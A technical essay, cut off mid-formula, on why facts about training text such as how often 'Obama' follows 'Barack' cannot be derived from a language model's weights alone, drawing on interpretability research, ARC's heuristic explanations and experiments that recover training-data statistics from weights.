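# Training-data statistics as premises in explanations of model behaviour

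## The question and the ideas it needs

Training-data statistics are measurable facts about the text a language model learned from, such as how often a word occurs, which word tends to follow it, and which words appear in the same sentence. Much of what a model does depends on these statistics, but they are facts about the text and, indirectly, its writers, rather than about the model. A researcher who tries to explain a model only by studying its internal workings will eventually need a fact about the training text that those workings do not supply.

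GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". The two words go together because a politician of that name became president of the United States and many people wrote about him. The network contains numbers that make "Obama" a very probable continuation, but it does not contain this history. A researcher could trace every calculation that leads from those numbers to the answer without learning why the words go together in the world. The question is how an explanation of the model's behaviour should treat that missing fact.

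### How text gets into a model

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, but "word" is close enough for most purposes. The model computes these probabilities from the input text by multiplying and adding with its weights, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, has 175 billion of them.

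Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts them at small random values and runs the model over an enormous body of text. At every position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and it turns the comparison into a score, the loss. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, use the standard form. For $N$ stretches of text, each with $T$ positions to predict, it amounts to

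$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{true next token at position } t \text{ of text } i)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing the tokens before it. The loss is the model's average surprise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a model that gave the true token a probability of one half scores one bit at that position, a model that gave it one quarter scores two, and a model that was certain and right scores zero. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) The program then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times.

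An explanation of why a model gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack" doesn't need to mention presidents. "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text, so training produced weights that make "Obama" probable there, because such weights lowered the loss.

### Counting a very small corpus

A corpus is a body of text that someone has collected for study. Here is one of four sentences, without capitals or punctuation:

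- barack obama gave a happy smile
- the happy child gave a smile
- barack obama gave a speech
- barack gave the child a speech

It has 23 words in all, and nine different ones. The frequency of a word is its count divided by the total, so "barack", which occurs three times, has a frequency of 3/23, or about 0.13. A bigram is a pair of adjacent words, and a bigram count is the number of times the pair occurs in that order. "barack obama" occurs twice. Dividing by the count of the first word gives the share of occasions on which the second word followed it:

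$$P(\text{obama} \mid \text{barack}) = \frac{C(\text{barack obama})}{C(\text{barack})} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Co-occurrence is a looser measure that counts how often two words appear near each other, in any order and with anything in between. Researchers usually compare the count with what chance would give. In this example, "near" means "in the same sentence". The words "happy" and "smile" each occur in two of the four sentences. If they fell into sentences independently of each other, they would share one sentence on average (4 × 1/2 × 1/2), but they share two.

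| Pair | First word directly before second | Sentences shared | Sentences shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| barack, obama | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| happy, smile | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| barack, smile | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two measures rank the pairs differently even at this scale. "barack obama" is the stronger bigram, but "happy" and "smile" occur together further above chance, because "barack" is in nearly every sentence and would appear with most words anyway.

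Published definitions add similar refinements. To calculate their bigram statistic, Im and colleagues subtract the probability of a uniform random guess, which is one divided by the number of different words, from $P(\text{obama} \mid \text{barack})$ (here 2/3 − 1/9), then multiply the result by the frequency of "barack". Their context statistic measures how often one word appears anywhere before another in a text, averaged over positions. They proved that when a simplified type of network starts from very small weights, its weights stay close to combinations of these statistics during the early steps of training.

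Some of these statistics reflect grammar, such as the fact that a verb usually follows "to". Others reflect facts that have nothing to do with language. Jurafsky and Martin counted bigrams in 9,332 sentences from a system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. After "want", the next word was "chinese" with a relative frequency of 0.0065 and "english" with 0.0011. This ratio of roughly six to one reflects what people in Berkeley wanted to eat, not a rule of English.

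### Explanandum and premise

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Examples are that GPT-2 outputs "Obama" after "Barack", or that its loss on news articles has a certain value. A premise is a fact that the explanation uses without deriving it. In Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the premises must be true, at least one must be a law of nature, and the explanandum must follow logically from them.

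In the encyclopedia's example, an astronomer derives the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the present position and velocity of each. The astronomer has to observe or look up the present position of Mars because the laws do not yield it, but few people would call the derivation defective for that reason. Data statistics could be seen the same way, with the weights in the role of the laws and "Obama usually follows 'Barack'" in the role of the present position of Mars. Much of the dispute is about whether this comparison holds.

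Since premises have to be true, it matters which text a statistic describes. The training distribution is the source of the examples developers trained the model on, along with their frequencies. The input distribution is the source of the inputs on which someone measures the model's behaviour. The two can be the same but often differ. For example, developers may train a model on web pages and books, while the public sends it homework questions.

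The difference shows up in the loss. After "barack", a model that has learned the four sentences perfectly gives "obama" a probability of 2/3 and "gave" a probability of 1/3. On more text of the same kind, its average loss at that point is 0.92 bits. In letters from people who knew the man and mostly left out his surname, "obama" might come next one time in ten and "gave" the other nine. The model's average loss there would be 1.48 bits, even though its weights are unchanged.

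### Two ways of explaining a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, part by part, what computation a trained network performs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that its explanations be causal and falsifiable.

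The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues analysed has no layers between input and output. It converts the current token into a list of numbers and converts that list into a score for every possible next token, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics. Multiplying its two weight matrices gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Larger models of this family (transformers) keep the same direct path alongside their other components, and it often seems to help with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama", the same case discussed earlier.

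So the fact can be roughly located in the network. A researcher who looks there finds a number showing that the model favours "Obama" after "Barack". The number doesn't show whether people who write "Barack" go on to write "Obama", because it would look the same if someone had planted the pair in the training text ten thousand times.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a different type of explanation. ARC describes itself as a non-profit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests, and it currently does theoretical research on formal explanations of neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back as its executive director in 2026, writes that ARC would like to predict how often a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem by analysing how the model works. Nobody can do this for current models, although anyone can measure the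 rate by running the model many times. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

ARC is looking for heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation is an argument that gives a best estimate while assuming only the structure somebody has pointed out, and it can change when somebody points out more. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network takes strings of $n$ bits as input, and a simple argument from its structure puts its average output at 0. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC's estimator should return $100/2^n$, which is practically zero for any sizeable $n$, whereas a pollster would conclude that the average is about 1. The estimator counts the hundred inputs it has checked but doesn't change its estimate for the others, because no argument yet connects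 them to those hundred. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimate should move once the estimator receives it.

Such an explanation need not be human-readable. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a correlation between "happy" and "smile" in the output of a model like GPT-3. ARC hopes for an argument that explains this behaviour and is no larger than the model itself, which means up to 175 billion numbers.

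### Where the data comes in

This kind of deduction works well when a researcher can stipulate the inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) assumes that the inputs to a small, untrained network follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. It then estimates the network's average output from its weights without running the network, and for wide networks these estimates are more accurate than sampling.

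*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concedes that facts about what people write, such as how often they ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, have to be measured. This is awkward for ARC's programme, whose rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, because estimating a word frequency from a sample requires that assumption. Interpretability researchers have no such rule, but they also need facts about the text. Their account of the "Barack" entry can describe the weights completely without showing whether the entry makes the model's predictions better or worse on that text.

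A model's own predictions cannot substitute for missing training-data statistics, even though training fits the model to those statistics. GPT-2's probability of "Obama" after "Barack" gives the frequency in the text only if the model's predictions are accurate, and their accuracy is one of the things an explanation is supposed to establish.

A researcher can treat a training-data statistic in three ways, and each raises the problem of where an explanation may stop. The first is to take the statistic as given and use "'Obama' usually follows 'Barack'" as a premise. The second is to estimate the statistic from a sample of text, while still deriving what the model does with it from the weights. The third is to explain the statistic itself by deriving it from something prior, such as a latent variable, which is an unobserved cause, like the season of the year, that shifts the counts of many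 words at once.

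## What cannot be derived from the weights alone

Whether an explanation needs a training-data statistic depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Someone who asks why GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" may want to explain that one output, the model's behaviour over many inputs, how good its predictions are, or how it came to have its weights. These four things depend on the training data in different ways.

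### One output, many outputs, accuracy and origin

Write $x$ for the prompt, $w$ for the weights and $f$ for the architecture, the fixed recipe for combining the two. The model's output on one prompt is

$$f(x; w)$$

which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. Suppose that for the prompt "Barack" the list gives "Obama" a probability of 0.95. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can repeat the calculation and trace every step of it. No fact about any text comes in except the prompt itself. (A model that searches the internet or uses other tools is different, because its output also depends on what they return.)

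How often the model outputs "Obama" is another matter. Let $g$ equal 1 when "Obama" is the model's most probable next token and 0 otherwise. Its average over inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,g(f(x;w))\,]=\sum_x D(x)\,g(f(x;w))$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of inputs that are $x$. The weights determine $g$ for every possible prompt, but they don't determine $D$. If one prompt in a thousand ends in "Barack", and "Obama" is the top guess only there, the average is 0.001. For a chatbot that serves students of American politics it might be 0.02, with the same weights. ARC could stipulate the inputs to its random networks, but nobody can stipulate what the public will type.

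To work out accuracy or loss, a researcher also needs the right answers. The loss is an average over pairs of a prompt $x$ and the token $y$ that really came next:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log_2 f(x;w)_y\right]$$

Here $f(x;w)_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$. Sometimes the right answer follows from the prompt. For example, the answer to "17 × 24 =" is 408 whatever people write, so for arithmetic a researcher needs to know only which problems people ask. But a researcher cannot calculate the word that people write after "Barack" from the word "Barack" alone.

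The origin of the weights depends on the most facts:

$$w = \text{Train}(S, w_0, r)$$

where $S$ is the training text, $w_0$ the random starting values and $r$ the rest of the learning procedure, such as the loss, the order of the text and the moment when training stopped. None of this affects $f(x;w)$ once $w$ is known. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, supplies an extreme case. Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, to write the weights of a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart, without any training or test runs. One of the resulting networks had six non-zero numbers out of 4,610, and it kept the pole up in all 100 test episodes. Its behaviour has a complete explanation in terms of its weights, and no training data exists for anyone to find out about.

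### The same weights in two worlds

A thought experiment shows why the loss cannot be calculated from the weights alone. Two imagined worlds contain models with identical weights. In both, the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.95 after "Barack", and for simplicity all other words count as a single alternative with a probability of 0.05. Writers follow "Barack" with "Obama" 95% of the time in one world, but only 60% of the time in the other.

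When "Obama" comes next, the model's surprise is $-\log_2 0.95$, or 0.074 bits. When something else comes next, it is $-\log_2 0.05$, or 4.322 bits. The average loss after "Barack" is therefore

$$\text{95\% world:}\quad 0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.322 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{60\% world:}\quad 0.60 \times 0.074 + 0.40 \times 4.322 \approx 1.77 \text{ bits}$$

The loss is about six times as high in the 60% world, although the model's output on the prompt is exactly the same. No procedure can calculate the loss from the weights alone, because it would have to return two different values for the same input. The weights do determine how the loss depends on the true rate. If "Obama" follows with frequency $q$, the loss is about $4.32 - 4.25q$ bits. Analysis of the network can establish that formula, but finding $q$ requires looking at the text.

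Even a perfect model would have a higher loss in the 60% world, because the next word is harder to predict there. The lowest possible average loss in that world is 0.97 bits. This model's average is 1.77 bits, and the extra 0.80 bits come from assigning a probability of 0.95 where 0.60 would have been right. In the 95% world, the model's entire loss of 0.29 bits is unavoidable. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated in the 95% world and badly overconfident in the 60% world, and a researcher who examined only its internals could not tell which world it was in.

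A researcher who assumed the model's 0.95 was the true rate would calculate a loss of 0.29 bits regardless of the actual rate. If the actual rate were 60%, the real loss would be about six times as large.

If the model was trained on the text in question and the training worked, it is reasonable to rule out a 60% frequency in that text, because training would have pushed the model's probability towards 0.60. But neither condition can be established from the weights alone. The inference also doesn't apply when people use the model on text from a different source.

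### Not derivable, encoded, or brute

The two worlds show that the frequency of the pair "Obama" and "Barack" in the training text cannot be derived from the weights alone. The weights of a normally trained model still encode an estimate of that frequency, because the model's figure of 0.95 results from adjustments that the training text caused. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is an estimate of the room's temperature, but nobody can deduce the temperature from the height without assuming that the thermometer works.

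Calling the fact brute means that it has no explanation anywhere. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the network contains no explanation, and it is false here because historians can supply one.

Whether a fact has an explanation doesn't determine whether a model's weights encode it. Suppose someone invents a thousand first names, uses a quantum random-number generator to assign each of them one of two surnames, and trains a model on the list. The weights then encode a thousand facts that are about as brute as facts can be. By contrast, the share of next month's users who will ask for help with homework can be explained, for instance by school terms, but a model that finished training last year doesn't encode it except by accident.

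A researcher who mistakes "not derivable from the weights" for "brute", meaning that it has no explanation, may stop looking for one that exists outside the network. Confusing "encoded" with "derivable" means assuming that the model is accurate.

### Reading a table of word pairs

The case where the weights look most like a record of the corpus is the simplest model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the transformer with no layers between input and output. Its whole calculation is

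$$T = W_U W_E$$

where $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the model's input and output matrices and $T$ is the resulting table of scores for pairs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues observe that the optimal behaviour of this product is to approximate the bigram log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the share of occasions on which one token follows another.

Let $P$ be the true shares of the words that follow "barack" and $Q$ the model's probabilities for them. The average loss on the word after "barack", $-\sum P \log Q$, is lowest when $Q$ equals $P$. The model computes $Q$ by raising $e$ to the power of each word's score and dividing by the total, so at the minimum the difference between two words' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. In the four-sentence corpus, "obama" followed "barack" two times in three and "gave" one time in three, so a fully trained model would score "obama"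 higher than "gave" by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Inferring the corpus from the table is less secure than inferring the table from the corpus, because different corpora and training procedures can produce the same table. A gap of 0.69 between "obama" and "gave" could arise because "obama" was twice as common. It could also arise if "obama" was three times as common but training stopped before the gap reached its fully trained value of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Or the two words might have been equally common in the collected text, and the training program might have used the sentences with "obama" twice as often.

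To read the table as a fact about the corpus, the researcher needs the premise that training minimised the average surprise on this corpus, used the sentences at their natural frequencies, and came close to the minimum. The word "optimal" includes all three conditions. Even then the entries are approximate. With 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, but the two matrices it is computed from, each with 768 numbers per token, contain about 77 million numbers in total, so the entries can't all be set independently.

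In larger models the same product appears as the direct path, and reading it is harder still. Other components also contribute to the prediction that "Obama" follows "Barack", and according to Elhage and colleagues the direct path represents a kind of residual, whatever those components leave over. Its entry may be far from the corpus statistic even when the model as a whole predicts the pair perfectly. (How far weights tabulate longer word patterns is disputed.)

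### How much training data people have recovered

Arguments about what is possible in principle could still mislead if, in practice, nearly everything about the training data could be recovered from the weights. Several recent experiments test whether it can, and they differ in how much the investigator had to know besides the weights.

In one test in Kundu's study, Claude Opus 5.5 identified a mechanism from the models' weights but could not tell which language each model was trained on. Kundu trained three small transformers to predict text one character at a time, one each on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Kundu then removed the matrices that connect the network to actual characters and gave Claude the remaining 7.1 million numbers. Claude could do any arithmetic on them but could not run the network. In all 15 sessions, it found the component that copies earlier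 text, which Kundu had identified separately by running the full models. It also named English as the training language in all 15 sessions, which was correct in only five.

Claude was partly responsible for that failure. It estimated that the Python model handled about 75 to 100 different characters and the others 26 to 38, which was a good clue, but it misinterpreted the difference. In the experiment that Kundu was replicating, which used different networks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts. But the clue is useful only to someone who already knows that Python code uses more kinds of character than romanised Japanese, and that knowledge comes from outside the weights.

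Some facts about the training data cannot be recovered from the weights, however well they are read. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten numbered classes. Given the weights as text, Claude Opus 5.5 named the dataset with 90% confidence, and a pattern in the last layer did separate the vehicle classes from the animal classes. Ahmed then renumbered the classes, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the group of four vehicle outputs at their new positions, but it named them by the usual CIFAR-10 order and got every pair that it interpreted wrong. Output 2, for example, usually means "bird" but now meant "airplane". Ahmed ran this control only once, but the point doesn't depend on the number of runs, because which number stands for which class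 is a convention set by whoever prepared the data. Someone could work out the numbering by running the network on photographs, but that would require data as well as the weights.

A correct answer can also mislead, because it may not come from the weights. When Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each part of the network, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It was relying on what networks of that size and shape are usually trained on.

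Investigators can recover more about the training data when they also have the model from before its last round of training. Developers often release both a general base model and a fine-tuned version, trained further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the two sets of weights to look for texts that could have caused it. The method takes a large pool of public documents and calculates how training on each one would change the base model's weights. It then picks documents one at a time so that their combined effect would move the base weights towards the final ones. For classification tasks, it uses the fine-tuned model to label the documents.

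In one test, the hidden data were news articles in four categories, and the method chose from 10,000 Wikipedia passages that included none of those articles. A GPT-2 model trained on 1,000 passages chosen by the method classified news with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for a model trained on 1,000 random passages and 88% for one trained on the real articles. In another test, on Meta's Llama 3.2, the selected documents reduced perplexity (the loss, expressed as a number of equally likely next tokens) from 3.3 to 2.3, while the real data reduced it to 2.0.

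These substitutes are impressive, but they still differ from the training data. Morris and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between the selected sentences and the true ones. For the news task, it fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, while true examples scored 0.685 in a separate check. In the Llama test it hardly changed, from 1.331 to 1.329, which they attribute to a pool that already resembled the hidden data. Documents can push the weights in the right direction without having the right word frequencies. The choice of pool also matters a great deal. Accuracy on the news task was 36% when the pool contained film reviews instead of Wikipedia passages.

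Statistics about training data are easier to recover than the documents themselves. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what proportion of a fine-tuning set came from each of several categories, such as news topics. The method blends the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 ratios to imitate the missing course of training. For each blend, it measures how strongly labelled samples from each category would push the model towards its final weights. A small network, trained on other models whose proportions are known, turns these measurements into an estimate. Over four datasets, the average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an early Google language model, and 10.4 points for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 points for guessing equal proportions. For GPT-2, the method therefore removes only about a third of the error. It also needs the base model, a list of the categories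 and labelled samples from the same source, and nobody has yet shown that it works for large models after several rounds of training.

How much one can learn about training data from a model also depends on how its developers trained it. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then had each model generate thousands of new conversations, which anyone with the weights could do, and counted the women in them to estimate the original share. When that share was 30%, the estimate from Llama 1 models trained on whole conversations was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The estimate from models trained to predict only the doctors' answers was off by 36.5 points, at about 66%. Llama 1 already produced 64% women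 before fine-tuning, so the second estimate mostly reflected earlier training. An investigator who didn't know the training method could easily have mistaken it for the share of women in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers also trained dozens of comparison models by the same method on similar conversations with known shares of women, and learned how the frequencies of words such as "ovaries" varied with that share. This extra knowledge reduced the error from 36.5 points to 11.4.

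None of these figures is an upper limit. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to draw training texts out of a model. The method detected these texts more reliably than methods that passively observe the model, and the paper concludes that weights encode more about their training data than earlier techniques had revealed.

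A model's weights can store only a limited amount of information, so they can't contain a copy of a corpus that exceeds their capacity. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates, from hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds for GPT-3, its 175 billion weights could store about 79 gigabytes, and developers now train on many terabytes of text. The limit matters less for a small fine-tuning set, or for a statistic like the frequency of "Barack Obama", which takes only a few bits to record.

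Even complete knowledge of the weights may leave the training data undetermined. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights, because different batches of examples can produce nearly the same training step. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) replies that such batches are extremely rare under realistic data distributions, so anyone constructing a false training history would need very untypical examples. This makes the ambiguity less worrying in practice, but only by making an assumption about the training data, namely that they were ordinary.

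### Irreducible relative to a set of facts

All these results fit a definition that states what an investigator may use. Let $A$ be a set of allowed facts. A statistic is irreducible relative to $A$ if two situations are possible in which every fact in $A$ holds and the statistic has different values. If $A$ contains only the weights and the architecture, the two worlds are such a pair, and the rate at which "Obama" follows "Barack" is irreducible. With more facts in $A$, it may not be:

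| Allowed facts | Rate in the training text | Rate in users' text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Open | Open |
| The above, and training made the model match the training text at this point | About 0.95 | Open |
| The above, and users' text has the same rate of "Obama" after "Barack" as the training text | About 0.95 | About 0.95 |

Statistics are often only partly irreducible in this sense, because the allowed facts can narrow the range of values a statistic could have without determining its exact value. Labelled samples and a base model let us estimate the make-up of a fine-tuning set to within several percentage points. Knowing the training method narrows the range of possible values for the share of women among the patients.

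A brute fact cannot be derived even when $A$ contains every other fact about the world, and almost no statistic about text is brute in this sense. But any statistic can be derived if a researcher adds it to $A$, so showing that a statistic is derivable means little until the researcher has justified what $A$ contains.

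## How the data decides which connections matter

A network's weights alone don't establish how often people write "Obama" after "Barack", because that is a fact about text. But the weights determine every step of the network's calculation on every prompt, so a researcher who wants to know only how the network works might hope to ignore the text. One of the clearest arguments about whether this is possible concerns single-layer transformers, which are about the simplest language models that can use more than one word of the prompt.

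### Reading word patterns from the weights

A transformer's attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head calculates an attention score for every token so far, using that token and the current one. It then applies softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving shares that add up to one. Each token contributes to the head's output in proportion to its share, and a head "attends to" the tokens with large shares. In a model with one layer of heads and nothing else, this output directly raises or lowers the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

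Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of such models and found that each head amounts to two tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of a current and an earlier token. The other gives the effect of each earlier token on the logit of every possible next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first, such as "keep … in mind". Elhage and colleagues held that anyone can read these patterns from the weights without running the model, and that all the model's parameters were now "contextualized and understandable". They compared this to understanding a giant linear regression, which is too big to hold in one's head but whose algorithm is no longer mysterious.

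The tables also contain patterns that nobody writes. If one head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the effect of "keep" on the next token doesn't depend on which token attends to it. Elhage and colleagues called such entries bugs and wondered how much they increased the model's loss. Recognizing them as bugs takes knowledge of English, because nothing in the tables separates "keep … in bay" from "keep … in mind".

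### Four strings

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected to the claim with a counterexample. Suppose that all text consists of four strings:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The task is to predict the last character from the first three. The last character is T if the first two are A and C or B and D, and F otherwise, so knowing only one of the first two doesn't help.

Skip-trigrams cannot solve this task, because they give each earlier character a fixed effect. Let $a$ be the amount by which an A somewhere before the Q raises the logit of T relative to that of F. Define $b$, $c$ and $d$ in the same way, and let $q$ be the effect of the Q itself. To get all four strings right, the model needs

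$$a+c+q>0,\qquad b+d+q>0,\qquad a+d+q<0,\qquad b+c+q<0$$

Adding the two inequalities on the left gives $a+b+c+d+2q>0$. Adding the two on the right gives $a+b+c+d+2q<0$. No numbers satisfy both.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can still do it. At the Q, head 1 gives B an attention score of 100,000, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q itself a score of −100,000. After softmax, almost all the attention goes to B if the string has one, and otherwise to C or D. Attending to B doesn't change the logits, attending to C raises the logit for T, and attending to D raises the logit for F. Head 2 is the same, but with A and B swapped and T and F swapped.

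| Prompt | Head 1 attends to | Effect | Head 2 attends to | Effect | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | raises T | A | none | T |
| ADQ | D | raises F | A | none | F |
| BCQ | B | none | C | raises F | F |
| BDQ | B | none | D | raises T | T |

The score for C in head 1 is 0 in every string, but it matters only in strings without a B. A list of separate patterns omits this dependence on B. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned that softmax makes attention depend on all the earlier tokens, but did not pursue it.

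The example refutes the claim that one-layer transformers are just collections of skip-trigrams. The weights are still sufficient for the calculation, since the tables and the softmax together predict all four strings. Shlegeris also argued that understanding a parameter means knowing its role without having to study the other parameters or the data, but the data can change that role. If every string began with A, for instance, "C … Q" would always lead to T and "D … Q" to F, so head 1 would be an ordinary set of skip-trigrams and its largest entry, the 100,000 for B, would have no effect.

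Shlegeris also imagined a more realistic case, in which a head suggests related nouns in news articles. The same nouns can appear in code, where the suggestions would be wrong, so the head attends strongly to programming keywords and has no effect when they are present. Someone who read only the list of noun patterns would not notice that the head switches off in code. Nobody had shown that real models do this, and in an informal check, bigrams and skip-trigrams described real one-layer models moderately well. Shlegeris still concluded that researchers should accept that explanations depend on the data rather than try to avoid this dependence.

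### Olah's answer

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework that Shlegeris was criticising, accepted the example. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but not that the competition could produce this behaviour. Olah compared the competition to protein binding, where a protein with a higher binding affinity can block one with a lower affinity. A table of affinities is still correct, but its reader has to remember that blocking can happen.

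The comparison leads to two kinds of description. A global account lists all the affinities. It takes more work because it covers many combinations that never occur, but it can predict what happens in unusual conditions. An account tied to a distribution lists which proteins block which others in practice. This shows what normally matters, but it may fail when conditions change.

Olah preferred global accounts because Olah most wanted to know whether models would be safe on inputs unlike any they had processed before, where an explanation that holds only on a narrow set of inputs could fail. Olah had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and quickly found patterns that began to suggest an explanation. That explanation failed when Olah went back to the full range of training text, because the components that seemed to do arithmetic were also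 doing other things, and often mainly those other things.

Olah accepted that data helps in reverse-engineering a network, just as watching a program run helps in reverse-engineering the program. Olah was also willing, reluctantly, to let parts of an explanation rest on the whole training distribution, given a strong theoretical argument that this captured everything and would generalise. Olah conceded that an impartial account of the mechanism has to list both correct skip-trigrams and bugs, so telling them apart requires a distribution or a task.

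To combine the two, Olah proposed that a global account can be "bound" to a distribution. Someone who has the full table of affinities and learns which proteins are ever present together can work out which will block which. Likewise, for the four strings, the attention scores and their effects form the global account, and the data adds the fact that every string contains either A or B, and either C or D. Together they give a short description in which head 1 handles the strings with A and head 2 handles the strings with B. If someone later adds a string that contains both A and B, the description has to change, but the global account stays the same.

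This removes much of the disagreement, because both researchers now need a fact about the text to say what a connection is for. They still disagree about whether that fact should come in at the start or at the end. Neither had strong evidence, since Shlegeris's strings were artificial and Olah called the arithmetic study very casual. Binding also assumes that someone can produce a readable global account.

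### Connections that exist for lack of room

Olah suspected that the bugs might have an explanation that didn't depend on any distribution. Networks often represent more features (recognisable properties of the input, such as "this is French") than they have dimensions to keep them apart. This is called superposition, and it creates connections between unrelated features.

A simple case has three features in two dimensions. The best way to keep them apart is to give each one an arrow, with 120 degrees between any two. The connection between two features is the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 for a feature with itself and −0.5 for any two different ones. The −0.5 arises because three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, and it is not evidence of how the features are related in the world.

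Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this effect in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the remaining connections, which they called interference weights, were unrelated between the copies. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones could not separate the two kinds.

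An interference weight can be defined as the difference between a weight in the network and the corresponding weight in an ideal network with enough room for every feature. It can also be defined as a weight whose removal doesn't raise the loss, in which case the definition depends on the text used to measure the loss. The two definitions can give different results in practice. In tests on the same type of toy network, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that the method that best ranked connections by their effect on the loss was not the one that best recovered the connections known to belong to the target circuit.

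Overlap between features can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when certain features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap reinforces the right answer. On text where those features occur together less regularly, the overlap fits the signal less well. The statistics of the text help determine whether overlap is noise or a useful part of the mechanism.

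### From "IN" to "utions"

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for interference in a model trained on real text. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. All its parts pass information through a list of 256 numbers, far too few to give every token its own direction. Besides attention heads, the model has an MLP, a component that processes each position separately. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with an approximation made of 4,096 features that are easier to read, and tracked the error.

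They then multiplied out the matrices to get the virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one interpretable part on another, such as tokens on features or features on logits. There are about 331 million virtual weights, roughly a hundred times the number of original parameters, because each pair of parts now has its own number instead of sharing the 256.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. After "ACETYLCHOL" and "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". None of the three routes to the output puts "E" first. The direct route favours " Mrs", the attention heads favour "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three.

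The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training set. A researcher who interpreted the model by its largest weights would start with a connection that has never improved a prediction.

To find such connections systematically, Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, averaged over text. In general it is

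$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the changes that the weight makes to all the logits, and the variance gives each token the probability $p$ that the model assigns to it. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that acts on a single logit $j$, it simplifies to

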